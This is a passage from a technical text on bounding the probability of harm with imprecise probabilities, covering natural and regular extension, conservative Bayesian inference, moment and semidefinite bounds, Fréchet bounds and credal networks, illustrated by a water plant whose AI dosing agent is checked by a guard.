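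Algorithm 3 can also be much too cautious. In another example, which has six assessments with simple numbers, the upper probability of an event is 1/16. The algorithm gives 1 with ε = 10⁻⁸ and a value very close to 1/16 with ε = 10⁻⁹. But an extremely small ε is also risky, because a floating-point solver that tolerates violations of one millionth may treat 10⁻⁸ as 0 and give the unsafe answer again. Cozman warns that numerical instability is certain when m(ε) jumps at 0, so the solver should use exact fractions.

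Algorithm 4 is always exact. It first runs the marker procedure of Algorithm 2, but imposes the inequality only on the atoms outside B. The assessments that remain are the ones relevant to B, and Algorithm 4 then solves the program with ε = 0 using only those.

An assessment with conditioning event Bi remains in the calculation exactly when B has a positive lower probability given that B or Bi occurs, so the assessments must imply that B is not negligible compared with Bi. With the manufacturer's claim and no lower limit on P(G), none of the plant's assessments remain, so the upper probability is 1. With P(G) ≥ 0.04 in place of the claim, they all remain, and the upper probability is 0.15.

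Algorithm 5 is a shortcut that first runs Algorithm 3 and identifies which assessments have positive stakes in its solution. These assessments are sure to survive, so their markers can be set to 1 from the start, which leaves fewer unknowns. The improb method that computes lower expectations uses Algorithm 4, and its documentation reproduces the correct result for Example 12.

Most questions don't need this method. Walley and colleagues prove that the program with ε = 0 is exact whenever B has a positive lower probability, a condition that one ordinary linear program can check. Cozman offers a test that takes less computation and uses the solution already found. The test concerns the atoms outside B where the constraint holds with equality. If no assessment with a positive stake has a conditioning event that contains any of these atoms, the answer is the natural extension.

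### Regular extension

Some statisticians consider the answer from the program with ε = 0 correct. *Regular extension* conditions only the distributions in the credal set that give the observed event positive probability. The Charnes–Cooper program does the same, since it can't scale an event of probability 0 up to weight 1. Regular extension never gives a higher upper probability than natural extension, because it includes fewer possibilities.

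Regular extension drops every distribution that gave the observation probability 0. The argument for this is that 0 was the worst possible forecast of what happened, so there seems to be no reason to keep those distributions. Regular extension also needs only one linear program, and it often gives an informative answer when natural extension gives the interval from 0 to 1.

The argument for natural extension starts from a different view of conditional probability, which Cozman traces to de Finetti. On this view, P(A given B) is a basic quantity rather than one defined as a ratio, and it must satisfy P(A and B) = P(A given B)·P(B). If P(B) = 0, the equation holds for any value of P(A given B), so only the other assessments can restrict that value. The table compares the two rules at the plant.

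| Added to the plant's three assessments | Question | Regular extension | Natural extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(G) ≥ 0.04 | F given G | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | F given G | 1 | 1 |
| P(H) ≤ 0 | F given G | 0 | 1 |
| P(H) ≤ 0.000000001 | F given G | 1 | 1 |
| P(F) ≤ 0 | G given F | undefined | 0.3 |

The third and fourth rows give the best reason to prefer natural extension for safety work. Raising the limit on P(H) from 0 to one in a billion moves the regular extension from 0 to 1, because the guard might fail once in a billion runs, always during an overdose order. No test record could distinguish these two limits. Miranda and Zaffalon, in *Natural extension as a limit of regular extensions*, prove more generally that if consistent assessments are all loosened slightly, the regular extension of the loosened assessments approaches the natural extension of the original ones as the loosening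 shrinks to zero. Regular extension can therefore depend on a limit being exactly zero, while natural extension gives the answer that still holds if the assessments are slightly wrong.

In the last row, the engineers assume that the agent never orders an overdose, but it orders one. Regular extension then has no distributions left to condition, and Cozman suggests reporting that the model needs revision. Natural extension still returns the limit of 0.3, because the engineers assessed it directly for this situation. Miranda and Zaffalon contrast this with a cruder rule that returns the vacuous bound whenever the conditioning event can have probability 0. They argue that most approaches in the literature amount to that rule.

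If engineers believe the manufacturer, they can still get an upper probability of 0 from natural extension, but they have to enter the claim as P(F given G) ≤ 0, which applies when the guard has failed. Written this way, the claim is clearly strong, and a reviewer can ask for evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conditioning on a test record leads to the same kind of program, but the unknowns are now the prior probabilities of different failure rates. An assessor who can justify only part of a prior has a credal set of priors, and *conservative Bayesian inference* finds the worst posterior that any of them produces. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents an early version for safety-critical software.

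The plant's 149 runs without an overdose order can serve as an example. Let w(r) be the prior probability that the agent's rate of overdose orders is r. The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.02 is

Σ over r > 0.02 of w(r)·(1 − r)¹⁴⁹, divided by Σ over all r of w(r)·(1 − r)¹⁴⁹.

The posterior probability that the rate exceeds 0.02 is a ratio of two linear functions of the prior. Suppose the engineers were 80 percent confident before the test that the rate was at most 0.001, and had no other prior evidence. In the worst case, the prior puts 80 percent at exactly 0.001, the rate in that range least likely to produce a clean record, and 20 percent just above 0.02, the rate over the limit most likely to produce one. The posterior probability is then 1.4 percent. If the engineers had started with only 10 percent confidence, it would be 34 percent. These figures are degrees of belief,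 unlike the 5 percent of a confidence limit, so the engineers can add them to a harm bound.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to autonomous vehicles. They wanted 95 percent confidence that a vehicle causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States did in 2013, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Their assessor has some prior confidence that the vehicle is at least 100 times safer than those drivers, and is certain that its death rate is no lower than 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since even perfect software can't prevent every tyre failure. They proved that the worst prior always puts all its probability on just two death rates.

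| Method | Miles without a death needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian, 90 percent prior confidence | 69 million |
| Classical test, as in a widely cited RAND Corporation study | 275 million |
| Conservative Bayesian, 10 percent prior confidence | 476 million |

The worst case can thus require less driving than the classical test, but only because of a strong belief that someone has to justify beforehand. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the belief could be justified by a simple safety subsystem, without machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The same prior never supports a claim that the vehicle is more than 100 times safer, however far it drives. Deaths during testing also increase the driving required. To support a rate of 0.872 per 100 million miles after 43 deaths, the classical test needs about 5 billion miles, and the conservative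 method with 90 percent prior confidence needs about 79 billion.

Zhao and colleagues also asked how much a driving record from one city counts as evidence of safety in another. Suppose the vehicle has driven 69 million miles without a death in city A. If the assessor is certain that city B is no more dangerous, no further driving is necessary. If the assessor is 99 percent confident of this, the vehicle needs about 19 million more miles in city B, and at 80 percent it needs about 170 million. Beyond a certain point, further miles without a death in city A increase the number needed in city B, because such a good record makes it more plausible that A is exceptionally safe and B is not.

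A worst-case prior is valid only for the question it was computed to answer. The prior that minimises confidence in a given failure rate differs from the one that maximises the expected failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues show that substituting one for the other gives overly optimistic results. Engineers must therefore solve a new program for each question. The method can also supply inputs to a larger world model. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses it to estimate parameters for catastrophic failures from runs in which none occurred.

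### Later results

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider priors that fix the probabilities of any number of intervals of failure rates. They use a Dinkelbach-type iteration to find the lowest probability, over these priors, that the software will handle its next demands without failure. In one comparison, the assessor wants a 99 percent probability that the software will handle the next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without failure. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals, with boundaries at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, that number rises to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the shape of the prior within the intervals, for which an assessor rarely has evidence.

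With only two intervals, a single failure in the record reduces the worst-case probability to 0, and no number of later successes raises it. The worst prior puts all of the lower interval's probability on a failure rate of exactly 0 and the remaining probability on a rate arbitrarily close to 1. The observed failure then rules out a rate of 0. The assessor can avoid this result only with evidence that the software is probably very good but not perfect.

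Leaving out details of the observation can also make an assessment too optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records only "failure", the worst-case method does not necessarily cover both possibilities. The missing detail makes no difference until a failure occurs. After one failure, an assessor who knows its type and has a lower limit only on the total failure probability permanently loses all confidence, because the prior may give a good monitor zero probability of raising false alarms, so that one false alarm proves this monitor is bad.

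A positive lower limit on each type of failure makes recovery possible but slow. In one case, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct classifications before its first failure. It then needs about 10 trillion more to restore 95 percent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as the assessor with the untyped log would need. With the untyped log, the posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors for the possible combinations of failure types, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Salako and Muhammad therefore recommend computing the worst case for each combination and keeping the lowest. At the plant, engineers who know that the guard failed but not how should do the same for each way it can fail.

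All these results assume that successive runs are independent. The 2026 paper relaxes this assumption with a model in which each outcome can depend on the previous one, and solves it with Dinkelbach's method and a Charnes–Cooper linear program. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, the worst-case confidence first rises with the number of clean runs, then falls, and eventually approaches 0. A very long clean record may only mean that conditions have stayed favourable, and the model allows even a monitor with an unacceptable failure rate to have long favourable stretches.

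## Using moments and marginals

Evidence about a system often concerns averages or single components instead of the harm itself. At the water plant, the engineers may know the mean dosing error but not how often the error is dangerously large. They may know how often each safety device fails but not how often two fail together. A *moment* is the expectation of a power of a quantity, such as E[X] or E[X²], and a *marginal* is the probability distribution of one quantity or event by itself. Natural extension turns both into bounds on the probability of harm. But a continuous quantity has infinitely many values, so a solver can't list all the atoms.

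### Polynomials above the harm indicator

Let the dosing error X be the amount, in milligrams per litre, by which the dose exceeds the correct one, or 0 if the dose is too low. Suppose harm occurs when X ≥ 10. Every value of X is an atom, and the primal program searches over all probability distributions on the non-negative numbers. This is a *generalised moment problem*, which *Duality attainment and strict feasibility of the generalized moment problem* (2026) defines as an infinite-dimensional linear program over measures.

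The dual program still has only one multiplier for each assessment, plus the constant a. With limits on E[X] and E[X²], the weighted sum of the assessed gambles is a polynomial,

q(x) = a + λ1·x + λ2·x²,

which must be at least 0 for every x ≥ 0 and at least 1 for every x ≥ 10. In other words, its graph must lie on or above the harm indicator. The dual looks for the polynomial that achieves this with the lowest guaranteed expectation.

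| Assessments | Polynomial | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| E[X] ≤ 0.5 | x/10 | 0.5/10 = 0.05 |
| E[X] ≤ 0.5 and E[X²] ≤ 1 | x²/100 | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| E[X] = 0.5 and E[X²] ≤ 1 | ((19x − 8)/182)² | 0.75/91 ≈ 0.0082 |

The bound of 0.05 is an instance of Markov's inequality. Owhadi, Sullivan and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification*, explain it with a seesaw balanced at the mean. To get as much weight as possible at or beyond 10, one puts it exactly at 10, where it has the least leverage, and the rest at 0, where it has the most. The worst-case distribution therefore has probability 0.05 at 10 and 0.95 at 0. Adding the limit on E[X²] changes these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.99. The mean is then only 0.1, so the upper limit on the mean no longer affects the bound.

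The engineers can check the bound of 0.75/91 by hand. Expanding the square gives (361x² − 304x + 64)/33,124, whose expectation is at most

(361 − 152 + 64)/33,124 = 273/33,124 = 0.75/91.

The worst-case distribution has probability 3/364 at an error of 10 and 361/364 at an error of 8/19, or about 0.42. Its mean is 30/364 + 152/364 = 0.5 and its second moment is 300/364 + 64/364 = 1, so it satisfies both assessments and attains the bound. Only the lower limit on the mean matters, because the coefficient of x is negative. If errors average at least 0.5, ordinary errors account for part of the second moment and leave less of it for rare large ones.

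In this bound, 0.75 is the largest possible variance, 1 − 0.5², and 91 is 0.75 + 9.5². In general, a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its mean by d or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + d²). Bertsimas and Popescu (1999), in *Optimal Inequalities in Probability Theory*, point out that this always improves on the usual Chebyshev bound, σ²/d². They trace the inequality to an exercise in a 1937 textbook, while Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis*, credit it to Cantelli in 1928.

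Test data alone can't support any upper limit on the mean of X if X has no known maximum, because an error too rare to appear in the tests could be large enough to raise the mean by any amount. The engineers also need a physical limit on X, such as the pump's capacity. Even well-supported moments give weak bounds on very rare harms. According to Owhadi and colleagues, the aviation industry allows a catastrophic event with probability 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. To prove a bound that low from the second moment alone, the engineers would need E[X²] ≤ 10⁻⁷.

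### Why a few points are enough

The worst-case distributions above have only two points, although X can take any value. If a distribution has four or more points, probability can be shifted among four of them without changing the total probability, E[X] or E[X²], because keeping these fixed imposes only three linear equations on four probabilities. The reverse shift also keeps them fixed, and at least one of the two shifts doesn't reduce the probability of harm. Continuing that shift until one point has probability 0 removes the point, and repeating the process leaves at most three points. The same argument shows that m + 1 points are enough when m moments are fixed.

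The optimal polynomial shows where these points are. A worst-case distribution can have probability only where the polynomial equals the harm indicator, because probability anywhere else would make the polynomial's expectation exceed the probability of harm. The polynomial ((19x − 8)/182)² equals 0 only at 8/19 and, among harmful values, equals 1 only at 10.

Sometimes no distribution attains the bound. If harm requires an error strictly above 10, the bound is still 0.05, but distributions can only approach it, with their upper point just above 10. It remains the lowest bound that follows from the assessments.

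Real dosing errors don't take just two values, so these worst cases can look artificial. Engineers who can justify an assumption about the shape of the distribution can add it to the program. For example, they might assume that the density never increases, so larger errors are never more likely than smaller ones. Every such distribution is a mixture of uniform distributions from 0 to some maximum u, so the program can search over values of u instead of single errors. A uniform distribution from 0 to u has second moment u²/3 and, if u is above 10, a harm probability of 1 − 10/u. With E[X²] ≤ 1, the worst case puts weight 1/75 on the uniform distribution from 0 to 15 and the remaining weight on an error of 0. The bound falls from 0.01 to 1/225, or about 0.0044.

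### Why a grid can understate the bound

The easiest way to solve a moment problem numerically is to allow only a grid of values for X and use an ordinary linear program. This is unsafe because the grid excludes some distributions, so the computed maximum can be too low but never too high. *Revisiting semidefinite programming approaches to options pricing* (2021) describes a different restriction on distributions as an approximation from the inside, a description that also fits the grid.

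Suppose the engineers allow X to take only whole-number values, with E[X] = 0.5 and E[X²] ≤ 1. The worst distribution on this grid uses the points 0, 1 and 10, and the program returns 0.5/90, or about 0.0056. This is a third below the true upper probability of 0.0082, even though the grid includes the threshold of 10. The corresponding polynomial, x(x − 1)/90, satisfies the dual constraints at every whole number but is negative between 0 and 1, so checking only the grid points would miss the violation.

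A safe alternative is to treat bands of X as atoms, as with the chlorine concentration. The engineers then use the lowest value in each band for E[X²] ≤ 1 and the highest for E[X] ≥ 0.5. Bands of width 1 give a bound of 0.01, a width of 0.1 gives about 0.0090, and a width of 0.01 gives about 0.0083. All three bounds are sound, and they approach the exact answer from above as the bands narrow.

Li and colleagues use a grid of 10,000 to 20,000 points only to cross-check their main solver. Their software stops if the two results differ by more than 0.0001, and only a separate exact check can certify a bound.

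### Checking the polynomial everywhere

Semidefinite programming removes the need for a grid. It relies on the fact that a sum of squares can't be negative. Conversely, any polynomial in one variable that is never negative is a sum of squares.

A computer can search for the squares by writing the polynomial with a symmetric matrix. For a quadratic,

q(x) = G11 + 2·G12·x + G22·x².

This is a sum of squares exactly when the matrix G is *positive semidefinite*. For a two-by-two matrix, that means G11, G22 and the determinant G11·G22 − G12² are all nonnegative. A *semidefinite program* optimises a linear quantity over such matrices, subject to linear constraints, so a solver can look for the multipliers and the squares at the same time.

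The polynomial q(x) = ((19x − 8)/182)² is already a square, so it is never negative. The other condition is that q(x) ≥ 1 whenever x ≥ 10, and it follows from the identity

q(x) − 1 = (361/33,124)·(x − 10)² + (19/91)·(x − 10),

since neither term on the right is negative when x ≥ 10. A reviewer can confirm the identity by expanding it, without testing any values of x. The grid's polynomial, x(x − 1)/90, would fail this kind of check. To test a polynomial for x ≥ 0, one can substitute t² for x and look for squares in t. The result, t²(t² − 1)/90, is negative for t between 0 and 1, so no squares add up to it.

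Bertsimas and Popescu proved that if harm occurs when a single quantity X falls in an interval or beyond a threshold, one semidefinite program gives the exact bound on the probability of harm from any number of known moments of X. Requiring a matrix of moments to be positive semidefinite also tests whether the moments are consistent. For example, a distribution can have given values of E[X] and E[X²] only if the matrix with rows (1, E[X]) and (E[X], E[X²]) is positive semidefinite, which means E[X²] ≥ E[X]². The assessments E[X] = 0.5 and E[X²] ≤ 0.2 therefore contradict each other, because E[X²] must be at least 0.25.

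Solvers return rounded matrices, and optimal matrices are especially sensitive to rounding. For the polynomial above, G is 1/33,124 times the matrix with rows (64, −152) and (−152, 361), whose determinant is 0 because the polynomial touches 0. If a solver returned 63.99 instead of 64, the determinant would be negative and the proof would fail. Li and colleagues convert the solver's numbers to fractions, adjust them to restore the required identities, and check the matrices exactly. If the check fails, they try to prove a slightly weaker bound, which leaves room for rounding. In the example, raising 64 to 64.1 makes the determinant positive and adds only about 0.000003 to the bound.

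### Higher moments and several quantities

Adding another moment doesn't always lower the bound. Li and colleagues worked out exactly when a limit on *kurtosis* does, using formulas they found with an AI-guided search. Kurtosis is the expected fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when rare values lie far from the mean. If the mean dosing error is 0.5 and its variance is exactly 0.75, the two-point worst case has a kurtosis of about 119, so any limit above that leaves the bound at 0.0082. A limit of 9, the kurtosis of an exponential distribution, lowers the bound to about 0.00056. This may not be the lowest possible bound for a dosing error, which can't be negative, because the formula allows negative values.

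For several quantities with known means, variances and covariances, Bertsimas and Popescu give the upper bound 1/(1 + d²) on the probability of harm when the set of harmful values is convex. Here d is the distance from the mean to the nearest harmful point, measured relative to the variances and covariances. For a single quantity, d is the distance in standard deviations. In the example, d is 10.97, which gives 0.0082 again.

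The exact problem becomes NP-hard if the quantities can't be negative, or if the engineers also know third or higher moments. NP-hard means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. Concentrations and dosing errors are never negative, so the problem is usually NP-hard at a water plant. The engineers can ignore the fact that these quantities can't be negative, which makes the problem easy again for a convex set, and the bound is still valid.

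A more precise approach is to require sums of squares even in several variables, where some nonnegative polynomials aren't sums of squares and the search may therefore miss the best polynomial. Lasserre (2002), in *Bounds on measures satisfying moment conditions*, uses semidefinite programs to bound the probability of any region defined by polynomial inequalities. Allowing squares of higher degree can tighten the bound but makes the programs larger. *Chebyshev Inequalities for Products of Random Variables* (2016) calls such approximations safe because they always give upper bounds on the event's probability. *A unified framework for deterministic and probabilistic D-stability analysis* (2016) applies Lasserre's method to upper probabilities in control theory.

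### Optimal Uncertainty Quantification

Engineers may also be uncertain about how a system responds to its inputs. Owhadi and colleagues developed *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* for this situation. It finds the highest and lowest failure probabilities among the pairs of response function and input distribution that fit the available information. The system passes if the highest probability is within the acceptable limit and fails if the lowest exceeds it. Otherwise the information isn't sufficient to decide.

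Their reduction theorem extends the few-points argument to independent inputs. Suppose n′ limits on expectations involve all the inputs together and nᵢ limits involve only input i, counting an upper and a lower limit on the same expectation as one. The search then needs only distributions in which input i takes at most n′ + nᵢ + 1 values. Independence makes the whole problem non-linear, but the problem is linear in each input's distribution when the others are held fixed, so the few-points argument applies to one input at a time.

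Owhadi and colleagues applied this to a laboratory gun that fires a steel ball 1.778 mm in diameter at a steel plate. The three inputs are the plate's thickness (1.524 to 2.667 mm), the angle of impact (0 to 30 degrees from perpendicular) and the ball's speed (2.1 to 2.8 km/s). Failure means the ball doesn't perforate the plate. A formula fitted to 56 experiments gives the area of the hole, and the mean area is between 5.5 and 7.5 mm². With this one limit on an expectation, the calculation needs at most two values for each input.

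| Information, in addition to independence and the mean area | Upper bound on failure |
|---|---|
| How much each input can change the area, using McDiarmid's inequality | 66.4% |
| The same information, using the optimal bound | 43.7% |
| The formula for the area | 37.9% |
| The formula, and a median angle of 15 degrees | 36.5% |
| The formula, and a median speed of 2.45 km/s | 30.0% |
| The formula, and an angle of exactly 30 degrees | 28.0% |

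McDiarmid's inequality is a standard bound on how far a function of independent inputs strays from its mean. It gives an upper bound of 66.4 percent on the failure probability, while the same information supports a bound of 43.7 percent, so the method alone adds more than 20 percentage points. If all three inputs had uniform distributions, the failure probability would be only 3.8 percent. Owhadi and colleagues attribute the gap between 28.0 and 3.8 percent to missing information, since no method could prove an upper bound below 28.0 percent from the assumptions in that row.

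In the worst case behind 37.9 percent, the plate has its minimum thickness with probability 0.621 and its maximum with probability 0.379. The ball always hits at 2.289 km/s, just too slow to perforate the thicker plate. The impact is perpendicular, even though a slanted impact makes perforation harder, because the mean hole area must be at least 5.5 mm². A perpendicular impact makes a hole of about 8.86 mm² in the thin plate. Since 0.621 × 8.86 is 5.5, the thin plates supply the whole required mean, which lets as many thick plates as possible fail.

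These figures are not equally reliable. The reduction to two values per input is a theorem, but the 37.9 percent figure and those below it come from a genetic algorithm, which improves candidate solutions by random variation and selection. If the algorithm missed the worst case, the reported bound would be too low. Owhadi and colleagues mark such numerical results with a special equals sign. The 43.7 percent figure comes from a proved formula, so it is better for a guarantee, even though it is higher.

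The method also helps to choose experiments. For each proposed measurement, it computes which results are possible if the system is safe and which are possible if it is unsafe. Suppose the acceptable failure probability is 30 percent and the experiment measures how often the speed is at least 2.45 km/s. In every unsafe scenario found, this happens at most 59.9 percent of the time, so a higher share would show that the system is safe. If the acceptable failure probability were 10 percent, the share would have to exceed 90 percent. According to *A Learning-Based Optimal Uncertainty Quantification Method* (2022), researchers have since used the approach for reactor design, soft tissue rupture and sheet metal forming.

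### Bounds for events with unknown dependence

Marginals leave the dependence between events unspecified. For n events A1 to An with probabilities p1 to pn, the atoms are the 2ⁿ combinations of events occurring or not occurring. The dual program has one multiplier for each event, and the best multipliers are simple enough to find by hand.

| Bound | Why it holds in every atom |
|---|---|
| P(at least one) ≤ p1 + … + pn | If at least one event occurs, the number of events is at least 1 |
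| P(all) ≤ the smallest pi | If all the events occur, the least probable one does |
| P(at least one) ≥ the largest pi | If the most probable event occurs, at least one does |
| P(all) ≥ p1 + … + pn − (n − 1) | The number of events minus (n − 1) is 1 if all occur, and otherwise at most 0 |

Since these are probabilities, they also cannot exceed 1 or fall below 0. Each bound is the best possible. For example, the probability that at least one event occurs equals the sum if no two events occur together, as long as the sum is at most 1. The probability that all occur equals the smallest pi if that event occurs only when all the others do. According to *Frechet inequalities via convex optimization*, such inequalities are implicit in Boole's work, and Maurice Fréchet derived them explicitly in 1935.

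### Three protection channels

The linear program can handle any combination of events, whereas the standard bounds cover only "at least one" and "all". Suppose the plant has three protection channels that fail with probabilities of at most 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and that harm requires at least two of them to fail. Bounding each pair by its less probable member and adding the results gives 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.04, while the linear program gives a tighter bound of 0.03.

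The proof uses a multiplier of one half for each channel. If at least two channels fail, half the number of failed channels is at least 1, so the probability of harm is at most (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.03)/2 = 0.03. Other multipliers prove the same bound. In the worst case, channels 1 and 3 fail together with probability 0.01, channels 2 and 3 fail together with probability 0.02, and no channel fails alone. If the channels failed independently at their limits, the probability of harm would be about 0.0011.

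Suppose the engineers can also show that channels 2 and 3 both fail with probability at most 0.001. Any two failures either include channel 1 or consist of channels 2 and 3, so the bound falls to 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011. The benefit depends on which pair they study:

| Pair with a joint failure probability of at most 0.001 | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| Channels 1 and 2 | 0.03 |
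| Channels 1 and 3 | 0.021 |
| Channels 2 and 3 | 0.011 |
| Every pair | 0.003 |

Studying channels 1 and 2 does not improve the bound because they never fail together in the worst case. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pair's joint failure probability is at most 0.001, the engineers need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure, so they should solve the linear program before choosing which pair to test.

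### How far pairwise information goes

With more events, knowing the probability of every pair can tighten the bounds a great deal and still leave a wide gap. In *Linear Programming Bounds on the Union Probability*, Yang, Alajaji and Takahara bound the probability that at least one of N events occurs, given the probability of each event and each pair. The exact linear program has 2ᴺ − 1 unknowns. They propose a smaller one with ((N − 1)³ + N + 3)/2 unknowns, which is 2,058 instead of 131,071 for 17 events. The smaller program drops some constraints, so its upper bounds remain sound, and it is exact for up to five events.

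The table shows four of the artificial test systems. The last column gives an older bound that uses less detail about pairs but adds information about triples.

| Events | True probability of at least one | Sum of the probabilities | Bound from all pairs | Bound with triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.535 | 0.802 | 0.535 | 0.549 |
| 6 | 0.789 | 2.07 | 0.855 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.526 | 2.75 | 0.989 | 0.642 |
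| 15 | 0.168 | 1.26 | 0.591 | 0.216 |

For ten events, the pairwise bound is nearly vacuous. Even the exact pairwise program gives 0.983, so the smaller program isn't the cause. Adding information about triples brings the bound much closer to the true value, but evidence that three components rarely fail together is harder to collect than evidence that two rarely do.

Computing the tightest bounds on the probability of harm from the joint distributions of all pairs of components can also be hard. It is NP-hard when the harm is that more than k of n components fail, according to *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables*.

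### Marginals that fit no joint distribution

Joint distributions for overlapping pairs can be inconsistent with one another even when each is valid. Suppose separate test campaigns examine three channels two at a time, and each channel fails in 1 percent of runs in every campaign in which it appears. Channels 1 and 2 always fail together, and so do channels 2 and 3, but channels 1 and 3 never fail together. No joint distribution fits these results, because channels 1 and 3 would both have to fail whenever channel 2 does, which is in 1 percent of runs.

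The linear program detects the contradiction, and its multipliers prove it with the inequality

P(1 and 2 fail) + P(2 and 3 fail) − P(1 and 3 fail) ≤ P(2 fails),

which holds for all joint distributions. The test results would require 0.01 + 0.01 − 0 ≤ 0.01. Boole called such requirements "conditions of possible experience". Hansen and colleagues show how to obtain the complete list for any set of unconditional assessments from the directions in which the dual program's feasible region extends without limit.

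Results for channels 1 and 2 and for channels 2 and 3 are always compatible if they agree on how often channel 2 fails, because a joint distribution that makes channels 1 and 3 independent given the state of channel 2 matches both. The third campaign adds results for channels 1 and 3, so the pairs form a loop and can contradict each other even if they agree on how often each channel fails. A likely cause of such a contradiction is that the campaigns took place under different conditions. The engineers should then model those conditions explicitly, since no single distribution describes all three campaigns.

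### The link to optimal transport

If the engineers know the complete distributions of two quantities but not how the quantities depend on each other, finding the worst case is an *optimal transport* problem. The name comes from the task of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the material is probability, and a joint distribution is a plan that specifies how much of it moves from each value of one quantity to each value of the other. The program finds the plan that puts the most probability on harmful combinations.

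Suppose two pumps dose the same water, and each has an error of 0 with probability 0.9, 6 with probability 0.08 and 12 with probability 0.02. Harm occurs if the errors add up to at least 10, which requires an error of 12 in at least one pump or 6 in both. The dual program assigns a weight to each value of each pump's error, and the two weights must add up to at least 1 in every harmful combination. Weights of 0, 1/2 and 1 for errors of 0, 6 and 12 satisfy this. Their expectation is 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06 for each pump, so the upper probability of harm is at most 0.12.

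One plan attains this bound: errors of 6 always occur together, and an error of 12 in one pump occurs only when the other has no error. If the errors were always equal, the probability of harm would be only 0.10, because errors of 12, each large enough to cause harm alone, would coincide. With independent errors it would be 0.046. Engineers who assume that perfect correlation is the worst case would therefore understate the risk. Knowing only the means, rather than the complete distributions, gives a looser bound of 1.44/10 = 0.144 by Markov's inequality.

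## Adding independence to a factored world model

Multiplying failure probabilities can greatly lower a harm bound, but it requires independence, which linear constraints cannot express. Most large world models assume only that two components are independent once the state of whatever affects them both is known. This assumption makes the optimisation much harder, and engineers may have to accept a looser bound for large models.

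### Networks of local probabilities

A model with 20 yes-or-no variables has more than a million atoms, and nobody has evidence about each one. Engineers are more likely to know how a component behaves given the few things that directly affect it. A *Bayesian network* stores a world model in this form, as a directed graph without cycles whose nodes are variables. The variables with arrows into a node are its *parents*, and a table gives the node's probabilities for every combination of the parents' values. If each of the 20 variables has at most two parents, at most 80 numbers describe the whole distribution.

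The saving comes from assuming the *Markov condition*: given its parents in the graph, each variable is independent of all other variables except its descendants. The probability of an atom is then a product of local probabilities, one for each variable.

A *credal network* replaces each row of each table with a credal set, often an interval. Wijk, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness Guarantees for Credal Bayesian Networks via Constraint Relaxation over Probabilistic Circuits*, give two reasons to do this. The intervals can express the error in numbers estimated from data, and can be wider for combinations of parent values that rarely occur. They can also account for a change of environment by letting one local distribution vary freely while the rest of the network is kept.

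### A common cause at the water plant

Suppose that a power disturbance can affect both the agent's computer and the guard. Let C now be the event that a disturbance occurs, so the network has one arrow from C to F and another from C to G. The engineers can defend these limits:

- P(C) ≤ 0.1
- given C, P(F) ≤ 0.1 and P(G) ≤ 0.4
- given not-C, P(F) ≤ 0.01 and P(G) ≤ 0.02

With no independence assumption, the guard might fail every time the agent orders an overdose. The harm then has probability up to 0.1 during a disturbance and 0.01 otherwise, which gives 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. If F and G are independent given C, and also given not-C, the engineers can multiply within each case:

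0.1 × (0.1 × 0.4) + 0.9 × (0.01 × 0.02) = 0.00418

| Assumption about F and G | Computed bound on harm |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Independent given C and given not-C | 0.00418 |
| Independent outright | 0.0011 |

The last row shows an easy mistake. The limits imply P(F) ≤ 0.019 and P(G) ≤ 0.058, and multiplying these bounds gives about 0.0011. This is almost four times too low because an overdose order is evidence of a disturbance. In the worst case behind 0.00418, the order raises the probability of a disturbance from 10 to 53 percent, and so raises the guard's failure probability from 5.8 to 22 percent. Even 0.00418 could be too low if the agent and the guard share another cause that the network omits.

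### Products of unknowns

The model has eight atoms. Let x1 to x4 now be the probabilities of the four atoms in which C occurs: F and G, F alone, G alone, and neither. Independence given C means

x1·x4 = x2·x3,

and the four atoms without C must satisfy a similar equation. A linear program can't include either equation.

The engineers can instead use the local probabilities as unknowns. Let c be the probability of C, f1 and g1 the probabilities of F and G given C, and f0 and g0 those given not-C. Then

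P(H) = c·f1·g1 + (1 − c)·f0·g0.

The constraints are now simple ranges, but the objective contains products of unknowns. It is *multilinear*, meaning linear in each unknown when the others are fixed. Changing the unknowns also changes which evidence is easy to express. For example, "a disturbance at least doubles the guard's failure probability" becomes the linear constraint g1 ≥ 2·g0, but has products on both sides when written in terms of atoms.

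For the plant, the worst case sets all five unknowns to their upper limits, but the worst case for other harms can be harder to find. Suppose that two valves are open independently, each with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and that harm occurs if both are open or both are shut. If both probabilities are 0.3, the probability of harm is 0.58, and raising only one of them lowers the probability of harm. If both are 0.8, the probability of harm is 0.68. A solver that adjusts one unknown at a time can therefore stop at 0.58 and return a bound that is too low. Linear programs don't have such *local maxima*, but Cozman and colleagues warn in their overview of computing with credal sets that multilinear programs can have many.

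### Two meanings of independence

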